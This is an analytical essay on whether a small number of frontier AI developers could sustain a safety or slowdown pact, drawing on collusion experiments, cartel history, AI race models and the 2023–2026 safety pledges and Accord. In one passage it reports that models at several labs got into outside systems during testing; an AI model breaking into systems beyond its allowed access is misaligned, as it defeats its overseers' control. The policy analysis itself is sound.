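*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reviewed earlier experiments of this kind and reported a new series of 25-round markets that differed only in the number of sellers, from two to five. Pairs of sellers colluded to some extent. Groups of three tended to sell about as much as theory predicts for competitors, and groups of four or five never colluded and often sold even more. On a scale where 0 is the profit theory predicts under competition and 1 is a perfect cartel's profit, markets with two sellers averaged 0.60, those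 with three 0.00, those with four 0.07 and those with five −0.27. There were only six to eight markets of each size, so the exact figures matter less than the drop from two sellers to three.

Sellers may need more than 25 rounds to learn to cooperate, so Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 rounds. Two-seller markets became increasingly collusive, but no four-seller market became permanently collusive, and average output in the four-seller markets stayed above the competitive prediction.

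Later work found a gentler decline. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined a meta-analysis of earlier experiments with two new ones, which had 368 participants. It found that collusion falls from two sellers to three and again from three to four. Earlier studies had not been able to establish the second drop. In the new experiment with equal sellers, which lasted 60 rounds, sellers who set prices went 83% of the way from the competitive price to the cartel price when there were two of them, 61% when there were three and 43% when there were four. For sellers who chose quantities, the figures were 63%, 40% and 28%. So four sellers who could not communicate still achieved a good part of what a cartel would have, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp line between few and many.

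Inequality between sellers reduced collusion about as much as adding a seller did. When one seller had a better product than the rest, collusion measured by profits was roughly half what it was among equal sellers, with either three or four sellers. Frontier developers differ in computing power, revenue and how worried they are about catastrophe, so the results for equal sellers probably overstate how much they would cooperate.

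All these comparisons are also hard to interpret because adding a seller changes the payoffs as well as the number of people who have to cooperate, as the last table showed. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (2021) reports experiments that varied the number of sellers while keeping the incentive to collude the same, and the number had no direct effect. If that is right, five developers are not at a disadvantage just because of their number. Their cooperation depends on how much each gains by cheating and how much it loses afterwards, and a pact can try to change both.

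The sellers in most of these experiments could not talk to each other, so they are a poor model of companies whose chief executives publish essays and give interviews about slowing down. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, compared price-setting markets with and without communication. Without it, pairs got halfway to the cartel price, while markets of four, six and eight sellers got 6% of the way or less. Talking raised profits in markets of every size, and raised them most in medium-sized markets, where sellers had failed to collude without talking but the group was still fairly small.

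That is probably the most useful laboratory result for AI developers, because by most counts there are between four and six of them. It also suggests that the discouraging findings about four and five sellers arose largely because the sellers did not communicate. Still, we can learn little from students talking for an hour or so about whether companies would keep promises that cost them billions of dollars. These sellers also never had to decide whether to join a pact, which public goods experiments test more directly.

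### How real cartels last and end

Actual cartels are larger than the models and the silent experiments suggest. Davies and Olczak found that prosecuted cartels have six members on average, often more, and that the members often differ considerably in size. They contrast these cartels with tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an explicit agreement. In its merger reviews, the European Commission generally expected tacit collusion only where the merger would leave two firms of similar size. The experiments Davies and Olczak reviewed supported this expectation.

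Their explanation is that economists have applied one theory, the repeated game, to two different kinds of collusion. The theory describes firms that watch each other and draw their own conclusions. Members of a cartel can meet, agree on who sells what, and settle disputes before they turn into price wars. An explicit pact among AI developers would be more like a cartel.

But we should not conclude that six is a safe number. Prosecutors find only some cartels, and a cartel with many members has more people who might confess, so large cartels may be overrepresented in the records. A cartel may also leave out part of its industry or raise prices very little. The records do show that groups of more than four can keep an agreement going without a court to enforce it, even when courts are trying to break it up.

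In a 2011 study of 81 international cartels active after 1990, the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow found no significant effect of the number of members on how long a cartel survived. That fits poorly with the repeated-play formula, in which each extra seller makes cheating harder to deter. But groups that were too large to sustain a cartel may never have formed one, in which case the number of members could matter a great deal without showing up in the data.

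The 2006 survey *What Determines Cartel Success?* puts the average life of a cartel at about five years, though many collapse within a year or so and others last for decades. Five years would be a long time for a pact among AI developers, given how much the technology changes in a single year.

Cheating does bring cartels down, but Levenstein and Suslow concluded that cartels have more trouble with new entrants and with revising the agreement when conditions change. The more durable cartels had ways to monitor members and to adjust their shares without conflict. In the 2011 study, cartels that had agreed in advance how to compensate members when sales shifted were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. Retaliation may be a sign that a cartel is already in trouble, so this doesn't prove that retaliating causes breakups. Together,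 the findings suggest that a pact needs more than threats to last, and that real cartels use something like the side payments that rescued the three unequal developers in the treaty game.

A cartel's high prices attract new competitors. A slowdown has a similar effect, because developers that are behind can catch up while the leaders wait. An established cartel can sometimes drive a newcomer out by flooding the market until the price collapses. The equivalent for AI developers would be to speed up again, which would end the slowdown they had agreed to.

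## Models of an AI race with fewer and more firms

Without a pact, AI developers go back to racing, as members of a broken cartel go back to ordinary competition. The worse the race is for them, the more they gain from a pact. Several researchers have modelled how the danger of such a race changes with the number of firms and how rivals respond when one firm slows down.

### A race won by skimping on safety

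*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models a very simple race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's own s, regardless of the losers' safety levels, and otherwise causes a disaster.

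A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally safe rival. But its AI also becomes riskier by ε, which matters in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The expected gain and harm balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en). Adding rivals leaves the gain unchanged but reduces the expected harm, because each team is less likely to have won anyway.

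The table is an original calculation from their formulas, with µ = 1.

| Teams | Disaster risk, e = 1, capabilities unknown | Disaster risk, e = 1, capabilities public | Disaster risk, e = 0.5, capabilities unknown | Disaster risk, e = 0.5, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 53% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% | 50% | 61% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |
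| 10 | 90% | 91% | 80% | 82% |

When capabilities are public, the leading team reduces safety only as much as it must to stay ahead. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, or total safety if the lead is larger than e. If the top two teams are tied, that level is zero. Leads are narrower on average when there are more teams.

The one exception to the rule that more teams are worse can arise when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, where capability matters far more than skimping on safety, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. With µ = 1, the risk rises from 56% to 72%.

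With five bitter rivals who know nothing of each other's capabilities, each team has a one-in-five chance of winning the race, and the winner's AI has a one-in-five chance of working, so each team succeeds 4% of the time. A pact by all five to choose total safety would raise that fivefold, to 20%. With two teams, the same pact would only double each team's chance of success, from 25% to 50%.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

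In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only how careful to be. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work.) Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work lowers the chance of existential catastrophe but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

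They also find a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, but firms race anyway. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

An invented example, simpler than their model, shows the logic. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a firm, every firm loses 400 if doom occurs, and five equal firms are racing with a 30% risk of doom. The winner can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50. A firm that drops out while the others race on still faces the risk of doom, so it expects −120. Staying in gives it a one-in-five chance of winning, which raises its expected value to −106, so it stays. All five would be better off if nobody built AGI.

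If the other four did stop, the fifth might still go ahead. It would no longer need to hurry, and if it took enough care to bring the risk down to 5%, AGI would be worth 75 to it. That would be free-riding, but much safer than the race.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical size, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend part of them on safety, while above it they make AGI riskier. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI riskier when there are few developers, though whether four or five is below the critical size depends on payoffs that nobody has measured. In some of the cases the researchers study, consolidation or a cautious public project can improve outcomes.

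Competition can lead firms to delay a release as well as rush it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms deciding when to release a system that may be unsafe. A large advantage from being first can push both to release too early. But if the firms' systems are alike and private testing is unreliable, each may wait for the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. This restraint requires no agreement between the firms, but it applies to releasing a system whose faults appear in time to withdraw it. It does less to restrain firms from training a system that could do irreversible harm.

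### Rivals that slow down in response

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the opposite of the leakage in treaty models. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off.

Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the same result. (The calculation below is original.) Suppose two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 don't know their capabilities, and certain success is worth 100. If both race, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and has an expected payoff of 25. If one team instead commits publicly to total safety before the other chooses, the other becomes the favourite. It then has more to lose from its own carelessness, so it raises its safety level to 0.82. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to 12%, and the committed team's expected payoff rises from 25 to 33.

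So a firm can benefit from restraint even when no rival has promised anything in return. However, the rival gets 54, more than the 50 it would get if both chose total safety. It slows down out of self-interest and would still refuse to sign a pact that required more restraint.

With five teams, one cautious team can no longer do this well. The next table covers the case where members commit to total safety and outsiders then choose what is best for themselves.

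| Members out of five | Outsiders' safety | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | – | 4 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 6 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 11 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.46 | 2.6 | 21 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 10 | 36 | 23% |
| 5 | – | 20 | – | 0% |

Outsiders become steadily more careful as the pact grows, but a team still has a strong incentive to leave the full pact of five. It would get 36 instead of 20, because the other four would keep the pact for 10 each rather than return to racing for 4 each. But no member would leave a pact of four. If one did, the remaining three would get 2.6 each by continuing, less than the 4 they would get by racing, so they would return to racing. The leaver would then get 4 instead of 10.

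The stable pact therefore has four of the five teams as members and removes about 70% of the risk. With three or four teams, the same calculation gives a pact of all but one. This is more hopeful than the standard treaty game, where a pact of three out of five secures less than half of the possible gain. But the teams face a game of chicken over who stays out, because the outsider does more than three times as well as a member.

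These numbers depend on two assumptions. The first is that members offer either total safety or nothing. If the remaining members could fall back on a modest level of caution, they would punish a leaver less severely. The second is that outsiders can see and believe the commitment. If a team said it was being careful while secretly racing, its rivals would relax because they believed a false claim.

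How rivals respond also depends on what the losers keep. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. If there is no catastrophe, every lab ends up with a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize worth Π. Arriving earlier makes a lab more likely, but not certain, to win the prize. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them.

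When one lab slows a little, its rivals become more likely to win the prize. They then have more to lose from a catastrophe, which gives them a reason to slow down. But with more than two labs, each rival's chance of winning also moves closer to even, where a little extra speed raises it the most, so rivals also have a reason to speed up. Gan shows that rivals slow down only if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs.

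Labs respond to a rival's restraint with restraint only if the prize makes up more than (N − 2)/(N − 1) of the industry's total value, where N is the number of labs. With two labs, this condition always holds. The prize must exceed half of the total value with three labs, two-thirds with four, and three-quarters with five. Armstrong and colleagues' race with e = 1 is the extreme case, in which losers keep nothing, so it makes a partial pact look more effective than it would be if losers kept something. If several AI companies can prosper whoever comes first, a slowdown by one might make the others go faster.

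The condition applies to small changes, and a drastic change can work even when a small one has no effect. In Gan's main scenario, three labs race through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The prize is exactly half of the total value, so rivals ignore a slight slowdown. But if one lab almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A rule that held all three labs to the same near-stop would cut it to 6%, so one lab's restraint achieves only about 27% of the reduction that the common rule would.

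Gan also estimates the value of a complete pact for different numbers of labs. The chance of catastrophe is 53% when two labs race, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Under the common rule, it is about 6% in every case. Gan took the 75% as an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the assumed risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers the risk for three labs by 21 percentage points rather than 69. In these comparisons, adding labs does not change the industry's total hazard at any given pace. If each additional lab brings its own hazard, a lab may do less research when it has more rivals, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

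### When holding back is an equilibrium

A voluntary pact also needs each developer to prefer restraint when the others are restrained. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when two countries would have this preference in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the think tank RAND. Each country develops AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to develop it receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the extra risk. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates wins with probability x, which is less than one half.

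Accelerating against a rival that holds back raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each country accelerates whatever the other does. If the gain is less than c, each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does, but will accelerate if it expects the other to.

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2, so accelerating alone adds 18 before the cost, c. If c is 10, a country gets 70 when both hold back and 78 when it alone accelerates, so restraint fails. If c is 30, accelerating alone gets it 58, and restraint can hold. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the first description of the race and invites readers to enter their own odds of doom. That is a sensible approach, since the type of game depends on how c compares with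 the value of a head start.

The RAND game has only two players, but it can easily be extended to test whether more players would make restraint harder. In its example, a country that accelerates is four times as likely to win as a rival that doesn't. If an accelerating developer keeps that advantage over each patient rival, the gain from breaking ranks is 18 with two developers, 20 with three, 18 with five and 12 with ten. The temptation therefore hardly changes over the range that matters for frontier AI, and falls with more developers than that.

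One accelerating developer is enough to expose everyone to the full risk, so a pact with a single holdout gives its members no safety, and they would do better to accelerate too. This makes near-complete pacts worthless but helps protect complete ones, because a developer that breaks the pact can expect the others to follow. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer gets 70 for keeping to the agreement and 78 for accelerating while its rival holds back, but only 60 once the rival has noticed and accelerated too. It therefore gains from accelerating only if the rival finds out too late.

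Abraham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when the countries choose each round, until AGI arrives, whether to accelerate or develop normally. Restraint can last if each country threatens to accelerate forever once the other does, AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, and normal development brings greater benefits before AGI arrives than mutual acceleration does. The researchers add that each country needs a way to verify what the other is doing.

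*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines the role of detection more closely, using a model in which two firms keep advancing until they choose to stop for good. A firm gains from one more step ahead of a rival that has stopped, but the step might cause a disaster that ends everyone's profits. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk of another step outweighs the gain. A firm can safely stop there because it knows its rival will see this and want to stop too. The argument extends to any number of firms, since each one that stops leaves a smaller group facing the same choice.

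If firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster also becomes an equilibrium. Even with fairly quick detection, each firm would prefer its rival to stop first. A firm must also believe that its rival is the kind that would ever stop, and if this trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Having few firms probably helps, because each firm has fewer rivals to monitor and needs to trust fewer of them to stop.

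Firms that can pause and start again face a similar problem. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race ahead of a safety threshold, which advances at a steady rate. When going beyond the threshold is only slightly dangerous, the firms race. When it is very dangerous, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen, and an announcement or a meeting could decide which. Pacing is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its latest models' capabilities until release, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

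Others doubt that danger makes firms hold back. The model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a "suicide region", a set of combinations of payoffs and competitive pressure in which firms rush to deploy for a decisive strategic advantage even though they expect to lose by it. Firms behave similarly above Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' critical market size. This is compatible with the more hopeful results, because a firm that is sure its rivals will carry on may as well race, however great the danger, but might stop if it could see them stopping.

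### Fewer firms, more concentrated power

If more firms make an AI race more dangerous, an obvious remedy is to have fewer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, but one or two companies would then control an extremely powerful technology. The economist Tyler Cowen prefers that all the leading developers, including Meta and Google, finish roughly level in a competitive market. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (2026), Cowen also describes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk as each sincerely believing that the others cannot be trusted with super-powerful AI. If they are right about each other, a merger that leaves one of them in charge is a bad way to make the race safer.

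None of these models includes what a winner might do with its power. A world in which a safe AI makes one company dominant counts as a success, so results that favor consolidation provide little evidence about whether it would be good for anyone else.

On the other hand, the close finish that Cowen wants is the most dangerous outcome in Armstrong and colleagues' race model when capabilities are public, because a leader with no lead takes no safety precautions. Reducing the enmity between teams may lower the risk without mergers. In the model's formula for the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the number of teams and the enmity between them appear only as a product, so halving the enmity lowers the risk as much as halving the number of teams.

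A pact can slow the race without changing the number of competitors. Under Gan's common rule, every lab still has an equal chance at the prize. But real developers don't start from the same position, so a pact that holds them all to the same pace preserves the leader's lead. Members would also share an interest in keeping newcomers out. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics have a similar worry about government intervention, that it would mainly protect incumbents and their profits.

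## Safety pledges that most frontier developers signed, 2023 to 2026

The race models depend on payoffs that nobody has measured, but we can also look at what the companies have signed. Between 2023 and 2026 they made four sets of safety pledges, and nearly every frontier developer joined most of them. The small-coalition paradox allows for broad agreements that require little of their members, so this wide participation counts against it only if the pledges require a lot.

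### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, and Apple followed in July 2024. Of the five companies now at or near the frontier, only xAI (now SpaceXAI), which Musk had launched in July 2023, did not sign. No Chinese developer signed.

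The companies promised to have testers attack their models before release, share information about risks, protect model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, points out that the companies promised nothing about open-sourcing models or about how to decide whether to release a model.

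The first version of the pledge covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so it did not apply to a company's next model if that model fell just short of the best on the market. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

Industry leaders observed that the commitments matched what the first seven signers were already doing, according to the National Law Review. The government did not enforce them. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) described them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

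Nobody had set up a way to check compliance, so outside researchers checked it themselves. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had met them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Meta 67% and Apple 13%. A company that did the work but didn't publish it could still lose points.

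All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, although some secrecy about weight security is reasonable. The July 2023 signers averaged 69% and the September signers 45%, even though both groups had had at least 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's business better. If so, the companies that had least to change signed first, as we would expect from the paradox.

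### Seoul and the twelve frameworks

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. All five frontier developers signed this time, as did three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, but DeepSeek and Moonshot did not. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) reports that the Seoul signers had until the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025 to publish a safety framework, and that 17 Chinese developers made a similar pledge of their own.

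In its framework, a company says which risks it considers intolerable and what it will do if a model comes close to them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the most demanding clause, a promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company cannot keep the risk below its threshold. As written, this is deeper than anything in the other three pledges, because it could stop a training run. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them.

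*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, explains that the pledge drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Those three companies therefore had little left to do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that 12 companies had published frameworks by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The eight signers that had not published one included all three Chinese signers.

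All five frontier developers published frameworks, compared with seven of the other 15 signers. This difference is weak evidence that small groups keep their promises, because three of the five had frameworks before they signed. The pledge could have prompted only the other two, Meta and xAI, to write one.

The companies' published frameworks were often weaker than their pledges. METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of the 12 frameworks. xAI was the only frontier developer whose framework had none. Anthropic's was among the eight, but the company has since dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally.

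*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A young industry will naturally do badly against standards that others took decades to develop. But a company that copied the best commitment any of its peers had made on each criterion would score 51%, so much stronger commitments were evidently possible.

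The wording also leaves the companies a lot of discretion. Many of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause. In February 2025 xAI described what it "would" do, but by August it had changed the word to "may" and dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards.

Several companies also measure risk against what their competitors' models can do. Meta's threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it no longer applies once a rival has released a comparable model. This is partly reasonable, because holding back a model achieves less when an equally dangerous one is already available. But it also means one careless developer could free the others from their promises, and Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could slip across the industry.

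### The European code

The European Union's general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, is the only one of the four pledges backed by law. The EU's AI Act places duties on every company that offers a sufficiently powerful model in Europe, and signing the code is one way to show compliance.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, as did Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rest, particularly the part on copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers were not on the initial list of signers.

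The safety chapter builds on the Seoul frameworks but is stricter about what they must contain. Signers must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their models have not yet reached, and give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Act scheduled enforcement to start in August 2026 and allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue.

The code is a poor test of whether a pact can last without outside enforcement, because the Act applies to Meta whether or not it signs. It does show who signs when a regulator will check the details. Of the five frontier developers, one refused and another accepted only part of the code, but four accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk.

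California's Senate Bill 53 also turns part of the Seoul pledge into law. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law may even encourage companies to write vague frameworks, since these are harder to violate.

### A testing framework for the companies in the room

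In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to develop a way for the government to examine the most powerful models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that he had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier version and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The version he signed described a voluntary collaboration.

Officials presented the resulting framework on 4 August to a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies there agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the main terms, citing people familiar with the process. A developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. During that time the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, and the developer's staff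 may have only limited access. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition.

A month's wait would be a real disadvantage in this industry, and no other provision in these arrangements comes as close to limiting developers' speed. But the review is optional, and officials asked for models close to launch, so a developer could do much of its other launch work during the wait. Semafor reported before the meeting that officials were also expected to base the framework on evaluations already under way.

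Smaller and open-source labs complained that a few dominant firms were shaping the rules in private. They fear that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models, and open-weight developers don't know whether they can submit their models at all. A company that had not been briefed would have to decide whether to opt in to rules it had not seen. In September a group of organisations asked the administration to publish the framework so that Congress could use it in drafting legislation (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

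The exclusion could help or hurt the companies left out. If government review signals approval, it is the sort of separate reward that Olson thought could hold a group together, and members have a reason to limit who gets it. But an open-weight developer avoids the delay from review, which gives it a chance to catch up. Nolan points out that the models that worry Washington most include the open-weight releases of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which seem to fall outside the framework.

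### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

All five American frontier developers therefore signed. The sixth company, Nvidia, also trains models, but it matters because of the chips it sells to the others. A chipmaker could in principle make a pact much stronger by refusing to supply companies that break it or stay out, but the Accord does not give Nvidia that role. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined all three earlier pledges, did not sign.

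No Chinese company was among the signatories either. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported both the signing and the president's refusal to cooperate with Beijing on AI safety.

The document is short, with one page of text and one of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a wire report that quotes much of it, describes four layers of controls and audits:

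1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

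The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards and accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law one day.

The Accord does not limit how fast anyone may train or release models, although it followed suggestions from AI executives that the industry should slow down. Meta could therefore sign it without contradicting its refusal to join the slowdown that Amodei proposed that month. Accounts of the text mention no deadline for setting up the four layers, no penalty for failing to do so, and no requirement to publish the auditors' findings.

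The accord has no legal force either. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

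The first layer was mostly existing practice. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the top labs already had such controls, though they do not always work. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had got into outside systems during testing. Incidents like those gave each developer its own reasons to tighten its controls, whatever its rivals did.

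The other three layers were less common. Stelling and colleagues had scored how firmly each company's published framework committed it to similar arrangements before the Accord existed:

| Company | Internal audit | External audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
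| xAI | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |

If the companies do what they signed, all five will have to add something, and Google, Meta and xAI will have to add a good deal. Even Anthropic, the strongest on outside review, had limited its reviewers to checking whether it followed its own procedures, while the Accord calls for checking whether the controls work. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the scores cover only what is in the companies' frameworks, and a company like Google may have auditors and committees that its framework doesn't mention.

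So the Accord probably has some substance, but it is cheap to follow. An auditor and a board committee cost a frontier developer very little compared with a training run, and neither has to delay a release. They may even pay for themselves. Huang said at the White House that safety "is how trust is earned", and a company that believes this has a commercial reason to hire an auditor whether or not its rivals do. Developers then have little to gain by staying out, so full membership is no surprise.

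It is not yet clear how far the companies have kept their promises. The government has since moved on to other initiatives. Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

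### Small numbers or easy terms

| Pledge | Frontier developers that signed | Most demanding term | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 4 of 5 | Testing before release | None |
| Seoul, 2024 | 5 of 5 | No development above a threshold the company sets | None |
| EU code, 2025 | 3 of 5, plus xAI in part | Measurable risk tiers, shared with a regulator | Fines under the AI Act |
| Accord, 2026 | 5 of 5 | Outside audits and a board committee | None |

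One reading of this record is that pledges work better in small groups. Six executives can meet around one table, which 200 governments cannot, and everyone notices if one is missing. When eight of the 20 Seoul signers failed to publish a framework, few people could have named them. If OpenAI or Google had been one of the eight, it would have been news. In Wang and colleagues' study, too, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

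The other explanation is that the terms were easy. Both pledges that all five developers signed lack penalties, while Meta did not sign the one backed by a regulator and xAI signed only part of it. That is a single case, and copyright had a lot to do with it, so it would be rash to infer a general rule from the table. But easy terms also explain why companies that had little in common with the frontier developers, such as Adobe and Salesforce, signed the 2023 commitments just as readily, which the small number of developers cannot explain.

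The evidence so far suggests that developers signed mainly because the terms were easy. Their small number probably helped to get everyone to sign, and peer pressure may have led Meta and xAI to write frameworks they would otherwise have put off. But none of the four pledges required a developer to lose ground to a rival under a fixed standard set by outsiders, as a slowdown would.

### What would show that a pledge has depth

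The same companies sign under both readings, so a longer list of signatures would not show which reading is correct. The difference is in what the signers would have done without the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to fulfil a pledge six months after making it, partly so that outsiders can tell whether anything changed.

A before-and-after comparison counts changes that were coming anyway as effects of the pledge. Comparing signers with similar companies that did not sign removes some of that error. In an invented example, the share of signers with an outside auditor rises from 20% to 80% after a pledge, while the share among non-signers rises from 10% to 50%. The signers' share rises by 60 percentage points, but 40 of those look like a general trend, which leaves an estimated effect of about 20 points. Even this estimate is doubtful if the signers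 were already planning to hire auditors, or if the non-signers copied them. The method is hardly possible at the frontier, because when all five developers sign, there are no similar non-signers to compare them with.

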